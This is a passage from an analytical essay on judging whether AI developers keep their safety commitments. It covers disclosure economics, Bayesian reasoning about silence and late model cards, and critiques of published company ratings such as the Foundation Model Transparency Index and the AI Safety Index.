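For the students, this gives T = 2.0 + 2 × cost. If the cost of disclosing is equivalent to 0.3 grade points, everyone below 2.6 stays silent and employers treat silence as a 2.3, which is still below average but no longer the lowest possible grade. If the cost reaches one grade point, nobody discloses and employers learn nothing from silence.

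Smith notes that a firm may keep quiet even about success if the news would attract competitors. An AI developer might likewise redact an efficient training method unrelated to any safety failure.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold even information whose disclosure would not affect their firms' future earnings. As Smith explains the model, investors do not know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. So when managers with bad news stay silent, investors cannot tell them apart from managers with no news.

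Suppose 30% of the students have not received their grades and cannot prove it, and that their eventual grades will be average. The cut-off is then about 2.71, which is also the expected grade of a silent student:

(0.3 × 3.0 + 0.7 × 0.35 × 2.35) ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.35) ≈ 2.71

Here 0.35 is the share of informed students who fall below the cut-off, and 2.35 is their average. Employers treat a silent student as a 2.71 instead of a 2.0, so a student with a 2.1 gains a lot by saying nothing.

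In Dye's model, managers who have no information have done nothing wrong. But when a safety framework requires a test, having no result may itself be a breach. A company that is silent about a required test may have skipped it, disliked the result, or not finished writing its report.

Readers may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game in which one player could reveal private information to another. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other players to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

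People who read system cards rarely get that feedback, because they seldom learn what a silent company knew. The experiment is a good reason to take silence seriously, but it doesn't justify extreme scepticism about AI developers, since outsiders often don't know whether the missing information exists.

### What silence does to the odds

The effect of a developer's habits is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that before the release, an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer ran a test with a good result, a 20% chance that it ran the test with a bad result, and a 30% chance that it did not run the test. The developer publishes good results by release day 90% of the time and bad ones 30% of the time. If it publishes nothing, the probabilities change as follows:

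| What happened | Before release | Probability of this and silence | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good result | 50% | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 10% |
| Bad result | 20% | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 29% |
| Test not run | 30% | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | 61% |

Each figure in the last column is the probability beside it divided by their total, 0.49.

Now suppose the developer usually publishes late, so that good results appear by release day only 40% of the time. After silence, the chance that the result was good rises to about 41%, the chance that it was bad falls to 19%, and the chance that the developer skipped the test falls to 41%. The likelihood ratio for a skipped test drops from about 3.7 to 1.6.

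The estimate should also change with time. If this developer publishes 90% of its good results within three months of release, but still only 30% of its bad ones, then its silence after three months is as strong a sign of bad results as the punctual developer's silence on release day. Observers should therefore record how long the developer took to report on its earlier models.

A bad result is not necessarily a breach either. The developer may have added safeguards in response, as its framework required, and decided not to publish the result.

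### Who tested Gemini 2.5 Pro

In April 2025, Fortune asked Google whether the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nolan and Kahn report that a spokesperson described "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" conducted before the model's release but did not address the question about the government institutes.

This silence was more informative than most. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK institute, and it had little reason to withhold a simple "yes" unless the institute wanted confidentiality. The spokesperson had also answered part of the enquiry, which makes it less likely that the press office missed the question. Readers could therefore suspect that no government body had tested the model before its release.

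Google gave a fuller answer at the end of August. It told Fortune and TIME that, as part of its development process, its models undergo checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Someone who read only this statement, which Nolan quotes, could easily conclude that UK AISI had tested the model before release.

But Google told TIME that the institute received the model only after its public release. Google may have counted the experimental and preview periods as "development", although anyone could use the model by then. The date the institute began its tests is not public.

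The suspicion was therefore right about the UK institute, but this doesn't show that no outsider tested the model before release, because the three private testers Google named (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) might have had earlier access. Neither August article reports whether the American institute tested the model before release.

It is less clear whether Google broke the Seoul pledge. Signatories promised to explain "how, if at all", outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing the risks of their models. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* calls Google's silence an explicit violation, while Nolan and Kahn call it a potential one.

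The words "if at all" support the critics, because they require an explanation even if no government took part. The pledge allows companies to withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. But Nolan and Kahn quote this exception as part of a different promise, and naming a government tester would hardly fall under it anyway.

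Google could answer that the promise concerns its general process, not each model, and that, like the rest of the pledge, it has no deadline. Google gives such a general explanation in a report on the OECD's transparency website, where it writes that it "may use additional external evaluators" when it needs their expertise. This reading is possible, but it makes the promise much less useful to someone who wants to know whether a government tested a particular model. There is good reason to criticize Google for taking more than four months to answer a simple question on a subject it had promised to explain, though whether it broke the promise is debatable.

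### The missing Grok 4 card

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. The card it later published has the date August 20, but TIME wrote at the end of August that xAI had still released no safety report for the model. TIME may have overlooked a new document, or xAI may have posted the card after the date printed on it. The date is also labelled "last updated", so there could have been an earlier version. An archived copy of the page from late August could settle this.

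It is hard to find a clear duty that xAI missed. Its August framework has the same date as the card, so it did not apply in July. It also contains no firm promise to publish benchmark results. A critic would have to rely on the previous version of the framework or the Seoul pledge, which xAI had signed but which sets no deadline.

We also can't infer much about the tests from the silence. xAI's August framework, the Grok 4 card and the Grok Code Fast 1 card are all dated within a week of each other, which suggests that the company was only then setting up its safety reporting. If so, xAI would probably have released Grok 4 without a card whether or not it had tested the model.

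The card shows that xAI evaluated Grok 4, but not when. xAI reported results for the versions "now available to our customers", so the results may be for the model as it was in August, with safeguards it lacked at launch.

This matters most for biology, which xAI called the area of highest concern because Grok 4 scored well above human experts. The company wrote that it had deployed filters against biological weapons across all its products, but did not say when. xAI may have tested the model and installed the filters before July and been slow to write the card, or it may have discovered the problem after launch. The date the filters went live would help distinguish these possibilities, and a reporter could ask for it.

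### When a developer has good reasons

Silence is sometimes the responsible choice. A report could teach someone how to make a weapon or get past a safeguard that the developer has not yet fixed. After an accident, lawyers may advise a developer to stop commenting because its statements could be used against it in court. Contracts with evaluators may prevent the developer from naming them.

Ordinary companies also withhold information. Smith cites research showing that American firms frequently redact contracts they file with the financial regulator. Other research finds that managers sometimes refuse to answer investors' questions about amounts, places and times, and attributes these refusals to commercial secrecy. A redaction or a refused question is therefore weak evidence of a breach by itself. A marked redaction is also more open than an omission, because readers know that the material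 exists.

But each reason for secrecy covers only certain information, and often only for a limited time. The danger of publishing a biology test's questions doesn't explain why a developer withholds the score, the pass mark or the date of the test. A security flaw justifies secrecy until the developer fixes it, and the developer can promise to publish afterwards. Legal advice after an accident can't explain a silence that began months earlier. An internal review may excuse not answering, as when OpenAI would not say whether its July model was Critical, but the excuse weakens once the review ends.

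If a developer cites confidentiality as its reason for not naming an evaluator, that claim can be checked with the evaluator. The developer needs another explanation if the evaluator doesn't object to being named, and it can still describe the test if the evaluator does. In the Grok 4 model card, xAI relied on unnamed third-party testing to conclude that the model was worse at end-to-end hacking than a human professional. It then judged that its basic refusal policy was enough for cyber risks, although it had added special filters for biology and chemistry. A contract might explain why xAI didn't name the testers, but readers also need to know what the testers tried, because xAI based a decision about safeguards on their results.

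Developers can support their reasons for withholding sensitive material without publishing it. They can let an outside evaluator read the full document and state whether the cuts change its conclusions, as METR has done with some of Anthropic's reports. Under the Seoul pledge, companies should also give their home governments the details they cannot publish. If a company said it had done this and the government confirmed it, that would be much more convincing than only citing security.

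A developer could also publish a hash of its unredacted report on release day. If it later gave the report to a regulator or the public, they could check that the file matched the hash. A match would show that the report existed by release day, though not that the tests were any good. Google and xAI could have answered the main question about their late cards this way.

### How critics can reward silence

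If critics punish only the flaws that companies disclose, companies have a reason to disclose less. Suppose a developer finds that it broke a minor rule. If it publishes this, it loses 10 points of reputation. If it hides it, it loses the same 10 points only if outsiders find out, which has a 20% chance. The expected loss from hiding it is 2 points, so the developer is better off saying nothing.

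Now suppose critics take off only 5 points for a flaw the company reports itself, and 4 points for leaving out a required disclosure. The expected loss from silence rises to 4 + 2 = 6 points, so the company does better by reporting the flaw. These numbers are invented, but they show why critics need to respond to missing documents as well as to bad news.

Criticism often depends on what evidence is available. Critics of the GPT-5.3-Codex and Grok Code Fast 1 releases, for example, relied on what OpenAI and xAI had disclosed in their cards.

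The attention a company receives can also depend on circumstances unrelated to its openness. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was worried about other companies too but had focused on Google because it was nearby (Google DeepMind's headquarters are in London). The number of complaints against a company is therefore a poor measure of how much it hides.

Companies sometimes volunteer bad news. Smith notes that they do so more often than the standard models predict, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear being sued for staying silent. Critics can encourage candour by giving companies credit for disclosure, and laws like SB 53 can increase the fear of being sued.

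A breach that a company reports itself is still a breach, even if the company deserves credit for disclosing it. But when a company had a duty to publish a result, a watchdog that grades companies should penalize an unexplained gap at least as harshly as a bad result. Otherwise, a company could improve its grade by deleting bad results.

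## Combining the evidence into a finding

An observer who has checked a developer's framework, dates, system card and press coverage often has several weak clues and no proof. The observer can multiply the odds of a breach by each clue's likelihood ratio only if the clues are independent, and clues about the same release often aren't.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a developer skipped a test its framework required before release. Three clues then turn up, with invented ratios: a late system card (2), an unanswered question about the test (1.5), and a press report that the company rushed the launch (3). If the clues are independent, the odds become:

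1/4 × 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 2.25, a probability of about 69%

But the rush could also explain why the card was late. If the press report already establishes the rush, the card adds nothing, and the observer should leave it out:

1/4 × 1.5 × 3 = 1.125, a probability of about 53%

### Counting a common cause once

To see why the card drops out, imagine that 60% of developers that skip a test also rush the launch, compared with 20% of those that run it. Imagine too that the card is late after 60% of rushed launches and 10% of unhurried ones. The ratios are then:

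- **Late card alone:** (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.40 ÷ 0.20 = 2
- **Rush alone:** 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3
- **Rush and late card together:** (0.6 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6) = 3

In this example, the late card is evidence about the test only because it suggests a rush. A second article about the rush, or an employee's complaint about long hours, could not raise the ratio above 3 either. If the press report were doubtful, the card would add some evidence, because it would make the rush more likely.

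The general rule for two clues, A and B, is:

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B among cases where A is already present

Observers seldom have the numbers to calculate this. They can instead group the clues by where they came from, such as one employee, one company statement or one tight schedule, and count each group once, using its strongest item.

Two clues can also suggest a problem that neither suggests alone. For example, if an email dates a test to March 10 and an announcement dates the release to March 3, together they show that the test came after the release.

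All the clues in one calculation have to concern the same duty, which here is the duty to run the test.

### How far the result moves

These ratios are judgements. Nobody has measured how often developers that skip tests publish late cards or ignore reporters, so an observer should try other plausible values. Each row below makes one change to the 53% calculation:

| Change | Chance of a breach |
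|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| The late card adds a little after all (ratio 1.3) | 59% |
| The reporter's sources saw only part of the work (press report 1.5) | 36% |
| The reporter quotes an internal document (press report 6) | 69% |
| The developer rarely answers reporters (unanswered question 1) | 43% |
| The observer starts at 10% | 33% |
| The observer starts at 40% | 75% |

A fair summary would put the chance between a third and three-quarters. Publishing "53%" alone would suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

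The calculation should also include evidence in the developer's favour. If the company released a dated summary of the test, and developers that ran the test on time were five times as likely to release one as those that didn't, the chance that the company failed to run the test on time would fall from 53% to about 18%.

### A scale of findings

Readers need to know what kind of evidence supports an accusation as well as how likely it is to be true. A scale with five findings can tell them:

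| Finding | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Documented breach | The text in force, and a record or admission that the developer did not do what it required | Anthropic's late tests in 2024 |
| Conduct inconsistent with the text | Public conduct that the best reading of the rule forbids, though an exception or a private decision might excuse it | xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1; OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex, on the better-supported reading |
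| Disclosure duty missed | A firm duty to publish, and dated copies showing that the document was late, incomplete or absent | Anthropic's incomplete change log for version 3.0 of its policy |
| Cannot be determined | Evidence that fits both breach and adherence, and a named record that would decide between them | Google's assessment of the February 2026 Deep Think update; OpenAI's duty to halt work on Astra |
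| Consistent with adherence | Public evidence that the developer met each part of the duty or that the duty did not apply, and no credible evidence against this | Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 without a definition of ASL-4 |

The scale ranks how well the evidence supports a finding, not how much harm the conduct could do. A documented breach may be a test that finished three days late, while a finding of "cannot be determined" may cover a skipped test for biological weapons risks.

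A finding of documented breach requires a record, so clues alone are not enough, even when they make a breach highly probable. In the invented case, the finding on the test is "cannot be determined". If the framework also set a deadline for publishing the card, the release would receive a second finding, "disclosure duty missed".

For most duties, the best finding a developer can get from public evidence is "consistent with adherence", because outsiders rarely see the private steps.

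A finding should also include the best rival explanation and the evidence that would change the author's mind. In the invented case, the company may have run the test on time and been slow to write the card. A dated test log would support that explanation. If the person responsible for the test said that nobody ran it, that would point to a breach.

Naming the evidence that would overturn an adverse finding tells the developer which document, such as a test log, would clear the company, and makes it harder for the author to dismiss that document later. Favourable findings should name such evidence too, because a leaked schedule could overturn a finding of "consistent with adherence".

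### What published ratings measure

Several groups have used much larger bodies of evidence to score whole companies. Most of these scores measure what companies promise or disclose, though journalists often cite them as if they showed whether companies keep their promises.

The clearest rating of what developers promise comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with lower scores for vague wording such as "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%, while the median was 18%.

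The scores depend only on the text of the frameworks, so a company could score well without keeping any of its promises. They also go out of date when the text changes. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

The detailed scores are more useful than the totals for checking adherence. G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, had promised annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic had promised outside reviews about once a year that would cover only whether it followed its procedures. None of the twelve companies had promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

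The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from training data and water use to risk thresholds. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources with help from an AI agent. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and the average was about 41.

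That average was 58 in 2024, but only nine indicators stayed the same, so the fall does not show how much more secretive companies became. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* cautions readers about the new criteria in its text but not in its headline. A better sign of declining openness is that 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

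*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring whether companies kept their commitments. It splits the eight 2023 White House pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies on them. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%.

But the researchers used only material that the companies had published by the end of 2024. A zero can therefore mean that a company broke its pledge, or that it kept the pledge and published nothing about it. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, a subject on which secrecy can be sensible. (The study gives two averages for this pledge, 17% and 22.9%. Only 17% fits the individual scores.)

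Some of the high scores are misleading too. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and related methods for identifying AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that made no such content passed automatically. A company could also earn a point for a helpful step even if something else it did worked against the pledge.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies on a mix of promises, disclosure and conduct. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence until June 3 on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas. It used public documents and a survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

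Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. One passage gives OpenAI a C+, but the company's score of 2.28 is below the 2.3 needed for that grade. A difference of 0.02 points can therefore separate a C from a C+, and one would expect reviewers to differ by far more than that.

The index includes test results and public incidents, so it covers more conduct than the other ratings. But a company can lose marks for military contracts or weak research without breaking its safety framework, and it can gain marks for policies it may not follow.

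The same company can look very different from one rating to the next:

| Company | Promises: Stelling and colleagues | Disclosure: Wan and colleagues | White House pledges: Wang and colleagues | Mixed: Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 46 | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35 | 83% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 20% | 41 | 77% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 31 | 67% | D+ |
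| xAI | 16% | 14 | Did not sign | F |

OpenAI's scores of 83% on the White House pledges and 35 on the transparency index can both be accurate, because the index requires much more detail than the pledges did. IBM's 95 on the index does not mean that it follows a safety framework well, and IBM was not among the companies whose frameworks SaferAI scored.

An observer using several ratings can also count the same evidence twice. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess frameworks, though its own panel decided the grades. The White House study shares two authors with the transparency index and borrows from its method. Agreement between these ratings about a company is weaker support than agreement between unrelated teams.

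An observer who has already counted a missing test report against a developer should not also count a low grade that partly reflects the same omission. The published evidence behind the grades is more useful than the grades themselves. Stelling and colleagues give quotations and reasons for all 780 of their scores, and Wang and colleagues give a justification for each of their 480.

### How the choice of cases distorts the picture

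Companies that publish more give critics more to criticise. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use earlier. No other company explained how its outside tests related to internal use, so none of them faced the same specific criticism. The institute still ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, so the panel did not simply penalise companies for disclosing more.

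Firm promises have a similar effect. If two companies behave identically, the one that promised specific tests by specific dates will have more provable breaches than the one that promised to "consider" testing.

Counting breaches, like counting incidents, is therefore misleading unless the observer also counts how many duties could be checked. Suppose two developers each have 50 duties and break five. If one publishes enough for outsiders to check 40 duties and the other enough to check 10, outsiders should expect to find about four breaches at the first developer and one at the second. Dividing by the number of duties checked gives a breach rate of about 10% for both.

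Watchdogs choose to pursue the cases that look worst. If a developer follows all 40 of its duties, but each has an independent 5% chance of looking suspicious from outside, the chance that at least one looks suspicious is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. A watchdog that publishes only that case may describe it accurately and still give a false impression of the developer.

The remedy is to choose which duties or releases to check before looking at the evidence, and then publish every result, including the unremarkable ones. The ratings have an advantage over individual complaints here because the raters apply the same criteria to every company.

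Reporters rarely cover a developer running a required test on time. Suppose 100 duties fall due across the industry and developers break five. If reporters cover four of the breaches and two of the 95 duties that developers met, breaches will make up two-thirds of the coverage, although the true rate is 5%. Someone who bases a starting probability of a breach on famous cases will therefore set it too high. Undiscovered breaches have the opposite effect, so outsiders cannot correct the estimate just by assuming that companies behave better than they appear to in the news.

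The people judging the evidence may also share assumptions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several members of its panel share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel sided against OpenAI in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Holding a view about AI risk is not a conflict in that sense, and people who know the subject well usually have views about it. But seven reviewers with similar concerns who read the same evidence do not provide seven independent opinions. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see whether the reviewers disagreed or whether one harsh grader lowered the average.

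Raters may have ties to the companies as well. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which it ranked third. Kevin Klyman, who co-wrote the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025. His co-authors say the scores were final by then and that one of them reviewed his work. A shared funder could influence several raters at once, so raters should disclose who funds their work as well as who employs them.

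### Developers' objections and the raters' answers

Mistral, which came last in the Summer 2026 index, told Axios that the institute's approach penalizes open models. Mistral publishes the weights of its models, so its business customers can decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. It also argued that open models let outsiders check what a few companies would otherwise decide in private.

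The objection is partly valid where a rating rewards control over a model after release, such as preventing users from training away its safeguards. But it does not explain why Mistral had no published safety framework, since open developers can write one, as Meta did while releasing open models. Stelling and colleagues list Mistral among six companies that had not published a framework despite committing in Seoul to do so. Mistral also had one of the lowest scores on the transparency index, even though Wan and colleagues rated it on a closed model and open developers scored higher on average.

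Some companies have declined to take part in ratings. One told the transparency researchers that it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said its staff were too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency did not suit a company that sells to businesses. The third reason is hard to accept, because the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses.

A more serious objection is that companies may do more in private than they publish. The raters largely accept this. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice and that it cannot verify companies' claims. Stelling and colleagues answer that frameworks are meant to let outsiders hold companies accountable, so the practices they scored ought to be public. That justifies giving a vague framework a low score, but not citing the score as evidence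 that the company skipped a test.

Companies can also argue that secrecy protects them from theft. Wang and colleagues accept that publishing everything about how model weights are secured would be dangerous, but they point out that at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of their indicators on weight security. This suggests that other companies could disclose more without helping attackers.

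One could also object to the standard itself, since nuclear power and aviation had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a more modest comparison. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve companies had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This shows that companies are willing to make stronger commitments, but not that they can keep them. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five leading developers, and Stelling and colleagues note that companies with less capable models may face less pressure to carry out their commitments.

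Some companies' objections have changed their scores. Wan and colleagues sent every company its provisional results, gave it a week to respond, and held longer discussions where needed. Scores then rose by almost 10 points on average, and AI21 Labs' score rose by 19. Some of the rise came from companies publishing new information and some from corrections, so the first scores were not necessarily wrong. But a watchdog working alone from public documents could easily miss as much, which is a good reason to send the developer a draft and invite corrections before publishing.
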